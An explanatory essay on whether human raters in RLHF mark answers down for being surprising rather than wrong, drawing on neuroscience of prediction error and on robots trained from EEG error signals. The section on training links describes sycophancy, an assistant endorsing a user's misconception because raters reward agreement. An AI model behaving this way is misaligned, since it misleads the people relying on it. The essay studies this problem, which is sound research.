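# Surprise Versus Wrongness in the Human Feedback That Trains AI Assistants

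## Surprise, error and how human feedback trains an assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn partly from human judgments. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and developers train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. This works well if people mark an answer down because something is wrong with it. But some research on the brain and on reasoning suggests that people often register an error when their expectations are violated, which a true statement can do as easily as a false one. If raters react this way, their feedback could push assistants toward confirming what the raters already believe.

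A vote about cake pans gives the idea. On LMArena, a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, one answer claimed that a 9-inch round pan is equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan. It beat an answer that got the sizes right. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled training data, published the vote as an example of users punishing accuracy, and the arithmetic supports that reading: the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches, the rectangular one 117. Nobody recorded what the voter believed. But suppose the voter had always thought of the two pans as interchangeable. Then the accurate answer was the one that looked like a mistake, and the voter marked it down for contradicting a belief. (Other explanations fit the same vote. The voter may have liked the winner's tone, or skimmed.)

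Surprise here means how far a statement or event departs from what a person expected, whether or not it is true or good. Wrongness means that a statement is false or an action is incorrect, whatever anyone expected.

### Four combinations of expectation and truth

A rater with the mistaken view of the pans could meet any of four kinds of statement.

| Statement | Expected? | True? | A rater who reacts to surprise | A rater who reacts to wrongness |
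|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Batter bakes faster in a thin layer." | Yes | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| "The two pans are the same size." | Yes | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| "The rectangular pan is nearly twice as large." | No | Yes | Rejects | Accepts |
| "The round pan is twice as large." | No | No | Rejects | Rejects |

Both raters behave identically on the thin layer and the giant round pan, so we can't tell them apart with any number of such cases. We need cases where a falsehood is expected or a truth is unexpected. Because people are right about most everyday things, a dataset full of everyday questions will show raters rejecting falsehoods at a fairly high rate whether they are reacting to surprise or to error.

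A useful experiment therefore has to establish what the person expected, what was true, and whether the response followed the expectation or the truth. Many studies establish only some of these. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023) asked crowd-workers to choose between answers that endorsed a misconception and answers that corrected it. They knew which answer was true and which one the workers chose, but they did not measure whether the workers held the misconception.

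A rater who sincerely wants to reward truth can rely only on her own beliefs and whatever she can look up, so if she rejects the correct pan size, she may be trying to reject a falsehood. The mixed cases separate responses that track the facts from responses that track expectation, but they don't show her motive. Her motive makes no difference to the model in training, since the recorded choice is the same. It does matter for the remedy, because a tape measure would help an honest but mistaken rater and would do little for one who simply dislikes contradiction.

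### From a comparison to a trained model

The standard way to turn such choices into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a process that starts with a model that developers have already trained to answer questions. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and a rater records a preference, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". On LMArena, the rater is also the user, the person who wrote the prompt, but a company that pays for ratings can have different people write the prompts and rate the answers.

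Much of what the rater thought is lost at this point. Lambert notes that early projects that used an eight-point scale still reduced the ratings to a binary signal before training. The record of the cake-pan vote would contain only a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, without the rater's reason. The chosen answer is not necessarily correct, since the rater picks the better of two answers and both may be wrong.

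Next, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for each answer, its score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the false cake-pan answer 1.5 and the true one 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 raters in 100 will choose the falsehood. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts.

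Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the training procedure computes a penalty, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, and changes the reward model to lower the average penalty. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 each time a rater chooses the false answer and 1.31 each time a rater chooses the true one. If 73 raters in 100 prefer the false answer, the best possible fit scores it about 1 higher than the true one. An answer's truth affects its score only by influencing the raters' choices.

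In the last stage the assistant writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the assistant's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Because the score is only a stand-in for quality, developers add a second term that penalizes the assistant for drifting too far from its starting point. The balance between the two is the optimization strength. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write it as β, with a larger β meaning a harder push toward high scores. (Lambert uses the same letter for the strength of the restraint, so a large β in his book is a small one in theirs.)

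The reward model also has to generalize. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for this kind of training, used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 for the final stage. These are a small sample of what people ask an assistant, and the reward model will apply whatever regularities it learns from them to prompts no rater saw.

As of 2026, RLHF is one of several components of training. For mathematics and similar work, developers also use rewards that a program can verify, which a rater's expectations don't affect. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI-generated preference labels in the latest models is unknown. The question about surprise therefore applies where people supply the labels and no automatic check exists, which includes most advice and much ordinary factual conversation.

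### Prediction error and predictive processing

Neuroscientists call a violated expectation a prediction error, which *How Prediction Errors Shape Perception, Attention, and Motivation* (den Ouden, Kok and de Lange, 2012) defines as the mismatch between a prior expectation and reality. An unsigned prediction error measures only the size of the mismatch, while a signed one also indicates whether the outcome was better or worse than expected. Someone who expects 5 dollars has a signed error of +3 if they receive 8 dollars and −3 if they receive 2. The unsigned error is 3 in both cases.

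The brain appears to use both signed and unsigned errors. When a listener has come to expect a series of rising tones, two identical tones in a row produce a larger response over the auditory areas, even though the repeated tone is not a new sound. This response is unsigned because the tone is neither better nor worse than expected. Signed errors are clearest in certain dopamine neurons in the midbrain of monkeys, which fire more when a reward is better than expected, do not change when it arrives as expected, and stop firing when an expected reward does not arrive.

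A rater can be delighted by an answer that produces a large unsigned error, as when an assistant solves a problem she thought hopeless. Surprise therefore explains why a rater marks down a true answer only if she experiences that surprise as bad.

Predictive processing is a family of theories that makes prediction error central to how the brain works in general. *The phantastic organ* (Friston and Parr, 2026) reviews a version in which the brain maintains an internal model of the world. Regions that handle more abstract information send predictions down to regions nearer the senses, which send back only what the predictions missed. The higher regions then revise their estimates, and the cycle repeats. How much they revise depends on precision, roughly the confidence attached to each signal. The revision is larger when the prior belief is vague and the observation is clear than when the belief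 is confident and the observation is noisy.

Surprise can help people notice that something is false. In den Ouden and colleagues' account, a prediction error "calls for an update", which is how a wrong belief gets corrected. They cite experiments in which exposure to an altered environment shifted even people's lifelong assumption that light comes from above. Similarly, a rater who is surprised to read "64 square inches against 117" may check the sum and change her mind about the pans. People who know a subject well have accurate expectations, so false statements surprise them, and their surprise is a good sign that a statement is false.

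Much of the evidence for predictive processing concerns how the cortex handles edges, tones and images, which does not explain how a person with time to think chooses between two paragraphs. *Predictive coding in psychopathology*, a critical review of the theory's clinical uses, calls the field "conceptually rich but still methodologically unsettled". The theory does suggest that a true correction should change a rater's mind least when she holds a belief firmly and has little trust in the assistant.

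### Statistical surprise and felt surprise

The word "surprise" can mean a statistical quantity or a feeling. Statistical surprise measures how improbable an event was under a given model. *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* gives the common formula, $S = -\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the event beforehand. An event with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of one eighth carries 3 bits. Felt surprise is what a person notices and could report.

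Statistical surprise and felt surprise can differ greatly. Any particular pattern of static on a television screen is extremely improbable, so each new frame has enormous statistical surprise, yet a viewer who has watched static for a few seconds is bored. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* discusses this "snow-screen paradox" and a proposed solution, which is to measure how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs. More static doesn't change them, so it isn't surprising by this measure. Other formal definitions of surprise exist, and they do not always give the same result for the same event, according to *Information Theoretic Characterization of Uncertainty Distinguishes Surprise From Accuracy Signals in the Brain*.

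In *Subjective, more than objective, expectation and surprise explain perceptual decisions during learning*, Clarke, Rittershofer and colleagues (2025) directly compared people's reported expectation and surprise with calculated values. Participants heard one of two tones, each of which predicted the tilt of a striped patch 75% of the time. They judged the tilt and then rated how much they had expected it (35 people) or how surprising they had found it (36 people). The researchers also ran a simple learning model over the same trials to compute what expectation and prediction error should have been. In both experiments, people's own ratings accounted for speed and accuracy better than the computed values did, though the margin for speed was slim. Because the ratings came after the judgment, participants who had just hesitated or made a mistake may have called the patch surprising for that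 reason. Judging striped patches is also very different from judging claims about the world. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about inferring a person's surprise from a probability.

Raters presumably act on what they notice, but much of the relevant brain research measures electrical responses at the scalp. Electrodes on the head pick up tiny voltage changes that arise when many nerve cells are active together. Researchers average these changes over many repetitions of one kind of event to obtain an event-related potential. Comparing the averages for two kinds of event shows when the brain's responses diverge, but only roughly where in the brain this happens, and it does not show what the person concluded.

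### Four links from expectation to training

Feedback can push assistants toward raters' beliefs through surprise only if four conditions all hold, and each needs its own evidence.

A rater's reactions have to follow what the rater expects. When that expectation is false, a true answer that contradicts it must seem wrong to the rater, not just surprising, since a surprise can also be pleasant.

Expectation, in turn, has to follow belief. This is almost trivially true for a statement about cake pans, but people also have expectations about the speaker. A rater who thinks chatbots are unreliable may expect a false answer, so a true one surprises her without contradicting anything she believes about baking.

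The surprise must also affect the labels. A rater may be surprised by an accurate answer, look the matter up and choose that answer anyway, leaving no trace of the surprise in the data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on survey research to argue that people routinely give answers without holding any real opinion, and that preference labels are often answers of this kind. Any labels given at random would obscure the effect of raters' beliefs as well as the effect of truth.

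Finally, training has to amplify the bias in the labels. Shapira and colleagues call a rater's tendency to favour answers that match the rater's own beliefs self-agreement. When the rater shares a user's misconception, self-agreement makes the rater more likely to prefer the answer that endorses it, and under conditions they derive mathematically, optimization amplifies this bias. The result is sycophancy, in which the assistant endorses a user's view when the facts or sound judgment call for correcting it. This happens only if the rater shares the misconception. If the user correctly thinks the pans differ and the rater thinks they match, self-agreement leads the rater to reward the assistant for contradicting the user.

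## Brain responses to unexpected successes and expected failures

When a person presses the wrong button in a speeded task, the voltage over the middle of the frontal cortex dips briefly. Neuroscientists call this dip the error-related negativity. *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing* (Holroyd and Coles, 2002) reports that it begins as the hand starts to respond and peaks about 80 milliseconds later. A similar dip follows feedback that a person got something wrong. Most of the evidence places the source of the error-related negativity in the anterior cingulate cortex, the part of the medial frontal cortex on the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

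People who watch someone else make a mistake show a smaller and later dip, called the observer error signal. In an early report, *Modulation of activity in medial frontal and motor cortices during error observation*, van Schie, Mars and colleagues (2004) recorded participants' brain activity while they did a task and while they watched someone else do it. In both cases, activity over the medial frontal cortex depended on whether the response was correct. The observer's dip arrives roughly 130 to 300 milliseconds after the action, depending on the task. Of the brain's known responses to error, this one is closest to a rater's situation, because observer and rater both follow a performance that is not their own.

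In most of the early studies, though, errors were rare, so each error was surprising as well as wrong, and a larger response to it could reflect either. Everyday questions in a preference dataset also make it hard to separate surprise from wrongness. Researchers can separate the two by making failure the likely outcome and checking whether the response is still larger for failures or is now larger for successes.

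### A signal for bad news or for any surprise

Two theories disagree about what should happen in that case. Holroyd and Coles propose that the dip is a teaching signal. The drop in dopamine firing that follows a worse-than-expected outcome releases the anterior cingulate from inhibition, which produces the dip at the scalp. The cingulate then uses the signal to improve performance on the task. For a single outcome with nothing to follow, the quantity involved is the signed prediction error

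$$\delta = r - V$$

where $r$ is what the person received (say 1 for a correct response and 0 for an error) and $V$ is what the person expected on average. Only a negative δ produces the dip. In support, Holroyd and Coles cite experiments in which the dip grew when people had more to gain from accuracy. It was also largest when a participant used both the wrong hand and the wrong finger.

Alexander and Brown (2011), in *Medial prefrontal cortex as an action-outcome predictor*, drop the distinction between good and bad. In their model, the medial frontal cortex keeps a separate prediction for each possible outcome and becomes active when a predicted outcome fails to occur. They call the total "negative surprise", where "negative" refers to something missing and does not mean unpleasant:

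$$\omega^N = \sum_i \max(V_i - r_i,\ 0)$$

Here $V_i$ is the predicted probability of outcome $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a person expects a correct response with probability 0.9 and an error with probability 0.1. If an error occurs, the missing correct response contributes 0.9 and the error contributes nothing, so the total is 0.9. The table shows the same calculation for a task in which most responses are errors.

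| How often errors occur | Outcome | Signed error, δ | Negative surprise, ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Error | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10% | Correct | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| 70% | Error | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 70% | Correct | +0.7 | 0.7 |

With only two possible outcomes, the two quantities have the same size and differ only in sign. When errors are rare, both theories predict a large signal after errors and little or none after correct responses, so the early experiments could not distinguish between them. When errors are common, Holroyd and Coles's theory predicts a smaller dip, still after errors, while Alexander and Brown's model predicts a larger signal after correct responses than after errors.

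Alexander and Brown simulated a task with a 70% error rate and obtained this reversal. Their model also reproduced many other findings from people and monkeys. However, they fitted its seven free parameters to ten measurements of behaviour and no brain data, so it predicts the direction of effects in the brain but not their precise size.

### A gamble that people expected to lose

Jessup, Busemeyer and Brown (2010) had already looked for the reversal in people. Participants in a brain scanner chose repeatedly between a certain 3 cents and a gamble. In one condition the gamble paid about 4 cents with a probability of 80%, and in the other it paid about 64 cents with a probability of 5%. Both gambles were worth 3.2 cents on average, so people had a reason to take either. Someone who took the 5% gamble wanted to win but expected to lose, whereas the earlier experiments had not separated the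 outcome people wanted from the one they expected.

The anterior cingulate responded more to losses when wins were frequent, as the older studies would suggest, but more to wins when wins were rare. The region that showed this reversal overlapped with the one that showed the ordinary error effect, so the two results did not simply come from different areas.

The sample was small. Of the 20 people with usable data, only the 14 who won at least once in both conditions could be included in the main comparison, and they averaged 2.36 wins each in the long-shot condition. The rare wins were also sixteen times as large as the frequent ones, so some of the extra activity may have been a response to the size of the prize. Brown is an author of both the experiment and the model, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

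Earlier scalp studies used a milder version, in which participants won about a quarter of trials. Several found a larger response to unexpected losses than to expected ones, but most of them found no reversal. Jessup and colleagues suggest that people are optimists who still half-expect to win when their chance is one in four, and stop expecting it only when the chance falls to one in twenty. If so, how often an outcome occurs in the laboratory is a poor measure of how much a participant expects it.

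### Watching someone else play the shell game

A gambler reacts to her own luck, whereas a rater judges an answer that someone or something else produced. The experiments closest to rating use a version of the shell game. A ball goes under one of two shells, the shells change places several times, and a player points a joystick at the shell where he thinks the ball is. The participant only watches from above and can follow the ball throughout, so she knows at once whether the player is right. The player is fictional, though the researchers introduce him with a name and a photograph, and a computer makes him right on exactly half the trials.

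In an ordinary trial, the observer expects the player to find the ball because the game is easy. In a trick trial, the ball secretly moves from one shell to the other during a rotation. The observer sees the move, but the researchers have told her that the player almost never does. She therefore expects him to point at the empty shell, and if he points at the ball instead, his success is unexpected.

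Kobza and Bellebaum (2013), in *Mediofrontal event‐related potentials following observed actions reflect an action prediction error*, recorded scalp responses from 16 observers. When the player made a choice the observer didn't expect, the response showed a larger dip over the middle of the frontal cortex, in the time range of the observer error signal. Whether the choice was correct made no difference. In trick trials, the observers' brains therefore responded more to the correct choice than to the mistake.

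The dip might instead be a response to error. A player who didn't notice the trick and still points at the ball must have slipped, since he was presumably aiming for the other shell. His choice is actually correct but a mistake from his own point of view, and an observer who puts herself in his place might register that mistake on his behalf. An experiment with two shells and a trick can't separate this vicarious error from plain surprise, because the same choices count as both.

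Albrecht and Bellebaum (2020), in *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions*, tried to separate surprise from vicarious error by changing the speed of the rotations. Each rotation took 850 milliseconds in half the trials, as before, and 255 in the other half. They told observers that the player would have to guess more often at the higher speed. Speed does not change which choices are slips from the player's point of view, so a response to vicarious error should stay the same. But an observer who thinks the player is guessing has little idea what the player will do, so a response to surprise should shrink.

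The researchers also measured what the observers expected, which many studies of this kind only assume. In 48 of the 468 trials, the game stopped before the player moved, and the observer predicted where the player would point. In slow games, observers predicted a correct choice about 35 percentage points more often without the trick than with it. In fast games, the gap fell to about 15 points. Speed made observers less confident in the player in trials without the trick, but made no reliable difference in trials with it.

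The brain recordings from the 33 people in the analysis are less clear-cut than the 2013 result. The researchers had predicted an effect of expectation between 250 and 420 milliseconds after the player's choice, where they had found it before, but it did not appear. In that window, errors produced a larger response than correct choices in fast games, while accuracy made no difference in slow ones. Expectation did have an effect earlier, at about 159 milliseconds. In slow games, unexpected choices produced a larger dip at that point, whether they were right or wrong, but only in observers who scored high on an empathy questionnaire. Those observers had also formed the firmest expectations, and empathy explained nothing more once the analysis took expectation into account. In fast games the early pattern reversed, with more expected choices tending to produce the larger dip, whereas the surprise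 account requires the pattern to shrink towards zero.

Albrecht and Bellebaum conclude that the response follows expectation rather than vicarious error. The change with speed counts against vicarious error, but neither account predicts a reversal. They explained the reversal after the fact, proposing that observers were unconsciously comparing fast trials with slow ones. They also chose the early time window after looking at the recordings. They plausibly attribute the early timing to a change in procedure, since observers in this experiment knew before each block whether it would contain tricks and could form their expectations in advance. They also warn that a sample of this size can produce false positives when the effect depends on differences between individuals. The 2020 experiment adds some support to the surprise account, but much less than a clean replication would have.

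The shell game has another limit as evidence about raters, which is that the observer is never wrong about where the ball is. She is surprised because the player, whom she expected to fail, succeeds. She is like a rater who thinks chatbots are unreliable and gets a correct answer from one, not like the rater who believes the two cake pans are the same size. Nobody asked the observers to mark the player's choices, but they could presumably have marked nearly all of them correctly, regardless of the activity in their frontal cortex at 159 milliseconds.

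### Knots, video clips and automated agents

Schiffer, Krause and Schubotz (2013), in *Surprisingly Correct*, found a similar result with a different method and expert observers. Participants spent about ten hours learning 16 sailing, climbing and fishing knots. They then watched videos of an actress tying the knots in coloured rope, and pressed a button whenever she made a mistake. Each pairing of knot and colour appeared five times and always ended the same way, so a red bowline might go wrong every time. In the scanner, half of the pairings switched, so that one that had always failed now succeeded, or the reverse.

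Among the 15 people in the analysis, the medial frontal cortex responded more to unexpected errors than to expected ones, and the same was true of successes. The researchers found no sign of a general difference between wrong and right knots in a spot that earlier work had linked to observed errors, even though the viewers could tell the two apart very well before and after the scan. Areas further back in the brain responded differently to wrong and right knots, though only at a lenient statistical threshold. This suggests that the brain can register wrongness and surprise in different places. The frontal effect did not survive correction across the whole brain, and the researchers established it by testing small regions. Participants' task in the scanner was to judge how many steps each knot had taken, so the brain activity did not accompany any judgment of correctness.

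Two other studies hold wrongness fixed and vary only how surprising the error is. In *Neural mechanisms supporting evaluation of others' errors in real-life like conditions*, participants watched video clips of people making mistakes, some of them in athletic feats such as figure skating. Errors that surprised the viewers activated the medial frontal cortex, while errors that did not surprise them activated visual areas instead. In *Learning From the Slips of Others*, people watched automated agents, and a scalp response that follows the observer error signal was larger when a reliable algorithm erred than when an unreliable one did. The observer error signal showed no significant difference, perhaps because it is so small. Both results fit either theory, since an unexpected failure also falls further short of expectations than an expected one. The second study does show that observers react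 to a machine's mistakes partly according to its record.

### Evidence for a response to error as such

In *Error, rather than its probability, elicits specific electrocortical signatures*, Pezzetta, Nicolardi and colleagues (2018) had participants watch everyday actions in immersive virtual reality. In some sequences, the actions went wrong more often than they went right. The errors still evoked the typical electrical signs of error monitoring, although an observer error signal that reflected only surprise should have disappeared or reversed. The rarer correct actions produced a stronger drop in the brain's alpha rhythm, which the researchers interpret as a general response to novel and infrequent events.

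Albrecht and Bellebaum reply that people may keep expecting simple everyday actions to succeed, however often they fail in the laboratory. A lifetime of watching people pick things up without trouble could easily outweigh an hour in a headset. This argument resembles the one about optimistic gamblers and has the same weakness. If a hidden expectation of success can explain every case in which errors produce the stronger brain response, no result could count against the surprise account. Asking participants what they expect, as the shell-game researchers did, partly solves this problem, though Albrecht and Bellebaum had to appeal to unconscious expectations even then.

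In other work, surprise and valence (whether an outcome is good or bad) affected brain responses at different times. In an experiment by Ferdinand and colleagues, described by Albrecht and Bellebaum (2023) in *Slip or fallacy?*, unexpected good and bad feedback produced early frontal responses of about the same size, but a later response was larger for the good feedback. With people's own mistakes, Maier and Steinhauser found that the early dip varied with how much an error mattered, not how likely it was, which is hard to reconcile with Alexander and Brown's model. Albrecht and Bellebaum, reviewing this literature, judge that the model fits observed actions better than Holroyd and Coles's theory does, but that the evidence on people's own errors is mixed. Much of the evidence on observed actions comes from their own laboratory.

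*Early Action Error Processing Is Due to Domain-General Surprise* (Choo, Mather and Wessel, 2023) is the most direct test of whether the brain has any process specific to error. Across two experiments, 76 people identified the direction of one arrow in a cluster. A triangle appeared after nearly every response, but occasionally an anchor, a frog or a helicopter appeared instead, even when the response had been correct. This let the researchers compare participants' own errors with surprises unrelated to error.

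People usually slow down after a mistake, and some researchers have argued that this is just a side effect of surprise. Choo and colleagues varied the pause before the next set of arrows. After a short pause, people were slower following both errors and odd symbols, but after a longer one they were slower only following errors. The scalp recordings changed in the same way. Early on, a pattern-recognition program trained to detect one kind of event could also detect the other, so the two patterns of brain activity must have had something in common. Later, errors left sustained activity that the program could tell apart from the activity after surprise. The University of Iowa's *Iowa researchers find brain separates outcomes when human error is the cause* (2023) gives the pauses as 350, 1,700 and 3,000 milliseconds and puts the separation at about one second.

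This is strong evidence that an error is more than a surprise to the brain. It is less clear what the later activity represents. A frog on the screen calls for no action, while a mistake is something the participant did and can avoid repeating. Wessel describes the later stage as the brain adjusting after something "that has to do with my own action". The later activity may therefore depend on responsibility as well as wrongness, and an observer or a rater is not responsible for the mistake she sees. This experiment was not designed to test whether observed errors produce the same late activity.

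### Quick reactions and considered ratings

The responses in the shell game were over in less than half a second, while a rater needs at least several seconds, and often much longer, to read the two answers being compared. Written claims also evoke other responses, such as the N400, which depends on how well a word fits its context. The findings above therefore suggest only that a person's earliest reaction to an unexpected success can resemble the reaction to a failure. They give little reason to think that a rater will still confuse the two when recording a preference.

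The early frontal dip does not correspond closely to what a person notices. *Are errors detected before they occur?* cites evidence that the dip can be larger for mistakes people are less aware of, and that people can be aware of a mistake when the dip is reduced or absent. Conscious detection is associated with a later response, which emerges several hundred milliseconds after the mistake. Because a rating depends on conscious judgment, the later response is more relevant, but the case for surprise rests mostly on the early dip.

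Time may therefore keep some kinds of surprise from affecting a rating. A rater who distrusts chatbots may be startled when one solves a problem correctly, but if she knows the subject, she can see within a few seconds that the answer is right, much as the shell-game observer can see the ball.

In each of these experiments, participants could check what happened against something they knew, such as the direction of an arrow, the position of the ball or ten hours of practice with knots. The rater who mistakenly believes that the two pans are the same size can check an answer only against that belief, so the true answer still looks wrong to her on reflection, and later processing that is specific to error would presumably work against it too. This is an inference, because none of these experiments gave observers a false belief about the facts. If it is right, asking raters to slow down will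 help when they are surprised by who is right. When they have the facts wrong, it will do little unless they use the extra time to look them up.

The distinction matters less when the feedback is quick. A user who taps a thumbs-down button after glancing at the first line gives the later processes less information. A machine that learns directly from an observer's scalp signals, as some experimental robots do, may receive the early reaction without the later judgment.

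## Machines trained on brain error signals

Some experimental robots and game-playing programs learn partly from scalp recordings of brain activity (EEG) in a person who watches them. A computer checks the recording for an error response after each action, so the person doesn't have to give ratings. Training then makes the machine less likely to repeat actions that produce this response, whether the response reflects error or surprise.

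Engineers call this response an error-related potential. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes the early dip as accompanied by a positive wave between about 200 and 500 milliseconds after the event. In a person who is only watching, the dip is the observer error signal. The response is attractive as feedback because it occurs automatically, without the observer having to keep stopping to press a button.

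### From a brain response to a reward

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, use a simple version of the method. A classifier, or decoder, takes a two-second stretch of recording and outputs $p$, its estimate of the probability that the stretch contains an error response. The reward for the action is

$$r = 1 - p$$

An action with a $p$ of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.1, and one with a $p$ of 0.2 gets 0.8. The reward is never negative, but the learning algorithm favours actions with higher rewards, so a low reward discourages an action much as a penalty would. The researchers add this reward, with a weight that sets how much it counts, to ordinary rewards from the task, such as points for success and deductions for collisions.

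The decoder needs training first. Researchers record the brain activity of people watching actions already labelled as correct or incorrect, and a training procedure adjusts the decoder until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible.

### A robot arm and three simple games

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a red can and carry it to a marked spot without hitting the groceries in between. They compared three kinds of reward. Sparse rewards gave points only for finishing the task and deducted points for collisions. Dense rewards added hand-designed points for staying close to an ideal path. The third kind replaced those hand-designed points with the decoded brain signal. Each training run lasted 150 episodes, and the researchers repeated the training five times with each of 12 people's recordings.

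| Stage of training | Success with sparse rewards | Success with brain signal | Success with dense rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Middle third | 1% | 17% | 25% |
| Last third | 0% | 39% | 54% |

For most people, the decoder distinguished errors from correct actions 70% to 90% of the time. That was enough to teach the arm a task it never learned from sparse rewards. Kim and colleagues call the result comparable to dense rewards. That is generous, since the arm succeeded 39% of the time with the brain signal and 54% with dense rewards, although success varied so much between runs that the size of the gap is uncertain. Of the three weights they tried for the brain signal (0.1, 0.4 and 0.7), the highest gave the best results.

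However, the 12 people's recordings came from an earlier experiment by Ehrlich and Cheng, in which they watched a real robot. Kim and colleagues replayed those recordings while the simulated arm practised, so nobody was reacting to the arm itself, and the simulation presumably determined which of its movements counted as errors. The experiment therefore shows that a noisy signal can teach a robot when the signal is usually correct, but it provides little evidence about how people would have reacted to this arm. The arm trained on brain signals also took less direct paths than the one trained on dense rewards. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the user's implicit preferences, but no user had expressed any preference about the arm's paths. A second robot study, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), found that decoded error responses sped up learning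 on a reaching task with obstacles, and that the success rate again depended on the weight.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), the forerunner of this work, did use people's reactions to the task at hand. Five people watched a program play three games, with a move every 1.5 seconds. In Wobble, the program moves a cursor left or right to a target. In Catch, it moves a cart under a falling egg, and in Maze, it finds its way to a fixed goal. In the simplest version of the method, each detected error response reduced the program's reward.

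Xu and colleagues scored the decoder by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen wrong move as more error-like than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.77 on Wobble, 0.83 on Catch and 0.89 on Maze. A decoder trained only on Catch still scored about 0.81 on Maze. This transfer matters because engineers who already knew the right move in every situation would have little need of an observer.

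Collecting a reaction to every move is tedious, so in a second version people watched only 10 or 20 sample games before training began. A model fitted to their reactions then supplied the extra reward. Xu and colleagues report that brain signals made learning 2.25 times as fast overall, and the second version needed about 76% fewer reactions than the first.

### What the decoder learns from its labels

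In these experiments, the researchers took the labels from the task. In Catch, the cart should move towards the egg, so they could mark every move as right or wrong without asking the observer. But the observer could see the egg and the cart too, so a wrong move was also one she wouldn't have expected from a competent player. A decoder could score well on such data by detecting surprise, wrongness or a mixture of the two, and we can't tell which from its accuracy. The shell-game experiments suggest that surprise may account for much of the early dip.

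In use, the decoder no longer has the labels and must rely on the observer's brain response. Poole and Lee therefore treat the error response as a proxy for a person's "subjective ground truth", meaning what that person thinks is correct.

Sometimes an engineer wants a signal that tracks the trainer's expectations. Poole and Lee describe an experiment in which a robot had to learn which action should follow each of several hand gestures. Only the trainer knew the pairing, and she could hardly be wrong about it, because the correct action was whichever one she had chosen.

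They also describe a study by Luo and colleagues that comes closer to the comparisons used in RLHF. A person watched two clips of a simulated machine and privately decided which was better. The computer then selected one at random, and an error response in the person's brain was taken to mean that it had picked the clip she had rejected. The decoder was right only 67% of the time, yet for most people the machine learned only slightly less well than it did from explicit choices. The error response in this design shows that the computer's selection differed from the person's, so if she had misjudged the clips, a perfect decoder would have passed on her mistake.

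### When the observer is mistaken

Suppose a maze has two routes to the exit. The left one takes 6 moves and the right one takes 10, but the observer hasn't noticed a gap in a wall and thinks the left route is a dead end. When the program turns left, she thinks it has made a mistake. The decoder puts $p$ at 0.8, so the correct turn gets a reward of 0.2. When the program turns right, $p$ is 0.2 and the worse turn gets a reward of 0.8. If this is its only reward, the program will learn to take the longer route, even though the decoder has detected the observer's reactions correctly.

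An independent task reward can correct this if it is large enough. If the exit is worth 1 point and each move subtracts 0.05, the left route earns 0.70 and the right route 0.50. If, for simplicity, the observer's reaction counts only at the fork, the total is the task reward plus the weight times $(1 - p)$.

| Weight on the brain signal | Total for left (shorter) | Total for right (longer) | Route learned |
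|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.58 | Left |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.82 | Right |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 1.06 | Right |

The program switches to the longer route once the weight exceeds one third. Kim and colleagues tried these weights, but the task rewards here are invented, so the one-third threshold doesn't apply to their robot. The general pattern holds for their robot too, in that a heavy weight helps when the observer is right and does the most damage when she is wrong. A mistake about the goal has the same effect, since an observer who thinks the arm should fetch the green bottle would punish it for reaching towards the red can.

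None of these studies gave an observer a false belief, so the example rests on the assumption that an observer will produce an error response to a correct move she believes is wrong. In the shell game, observers responded more strongly to an unexpected success than to an expected failure, which makes this assumption plausible.

Xu and colleagues built in two protections against bad labels. Their model treats each reaction as a noisy clue to what the observer thinks is right. This helps with random decoding mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many moves, but not with an observer's false belief, which produces the same wrong label at the same fork every time.

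The second protection, which shrinks the weight on the human signal as training goes on, would help more. After $n$ episodes the weight is $3e^{-n/80}$, so it falls from 3 at the start to about 1.1 after 80 episodes and 0.15 after 240, by which time the game's own score dominates. A mistaken observer would then slow the program down without misleading it permanently. But this works only because the game has a score that doesn't depend on the observer, and much of the advice people ask a chatbot for has no such score.

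Mistakes by the observer are also easier to correct in a maze. Once the program has gone through the gap and reached the exit, she can see that she was wrong, and her error response to the left turn should fade. Reading an answer about cake pans doesn't show her whether it is true.

### A signal that changes as the machine improves

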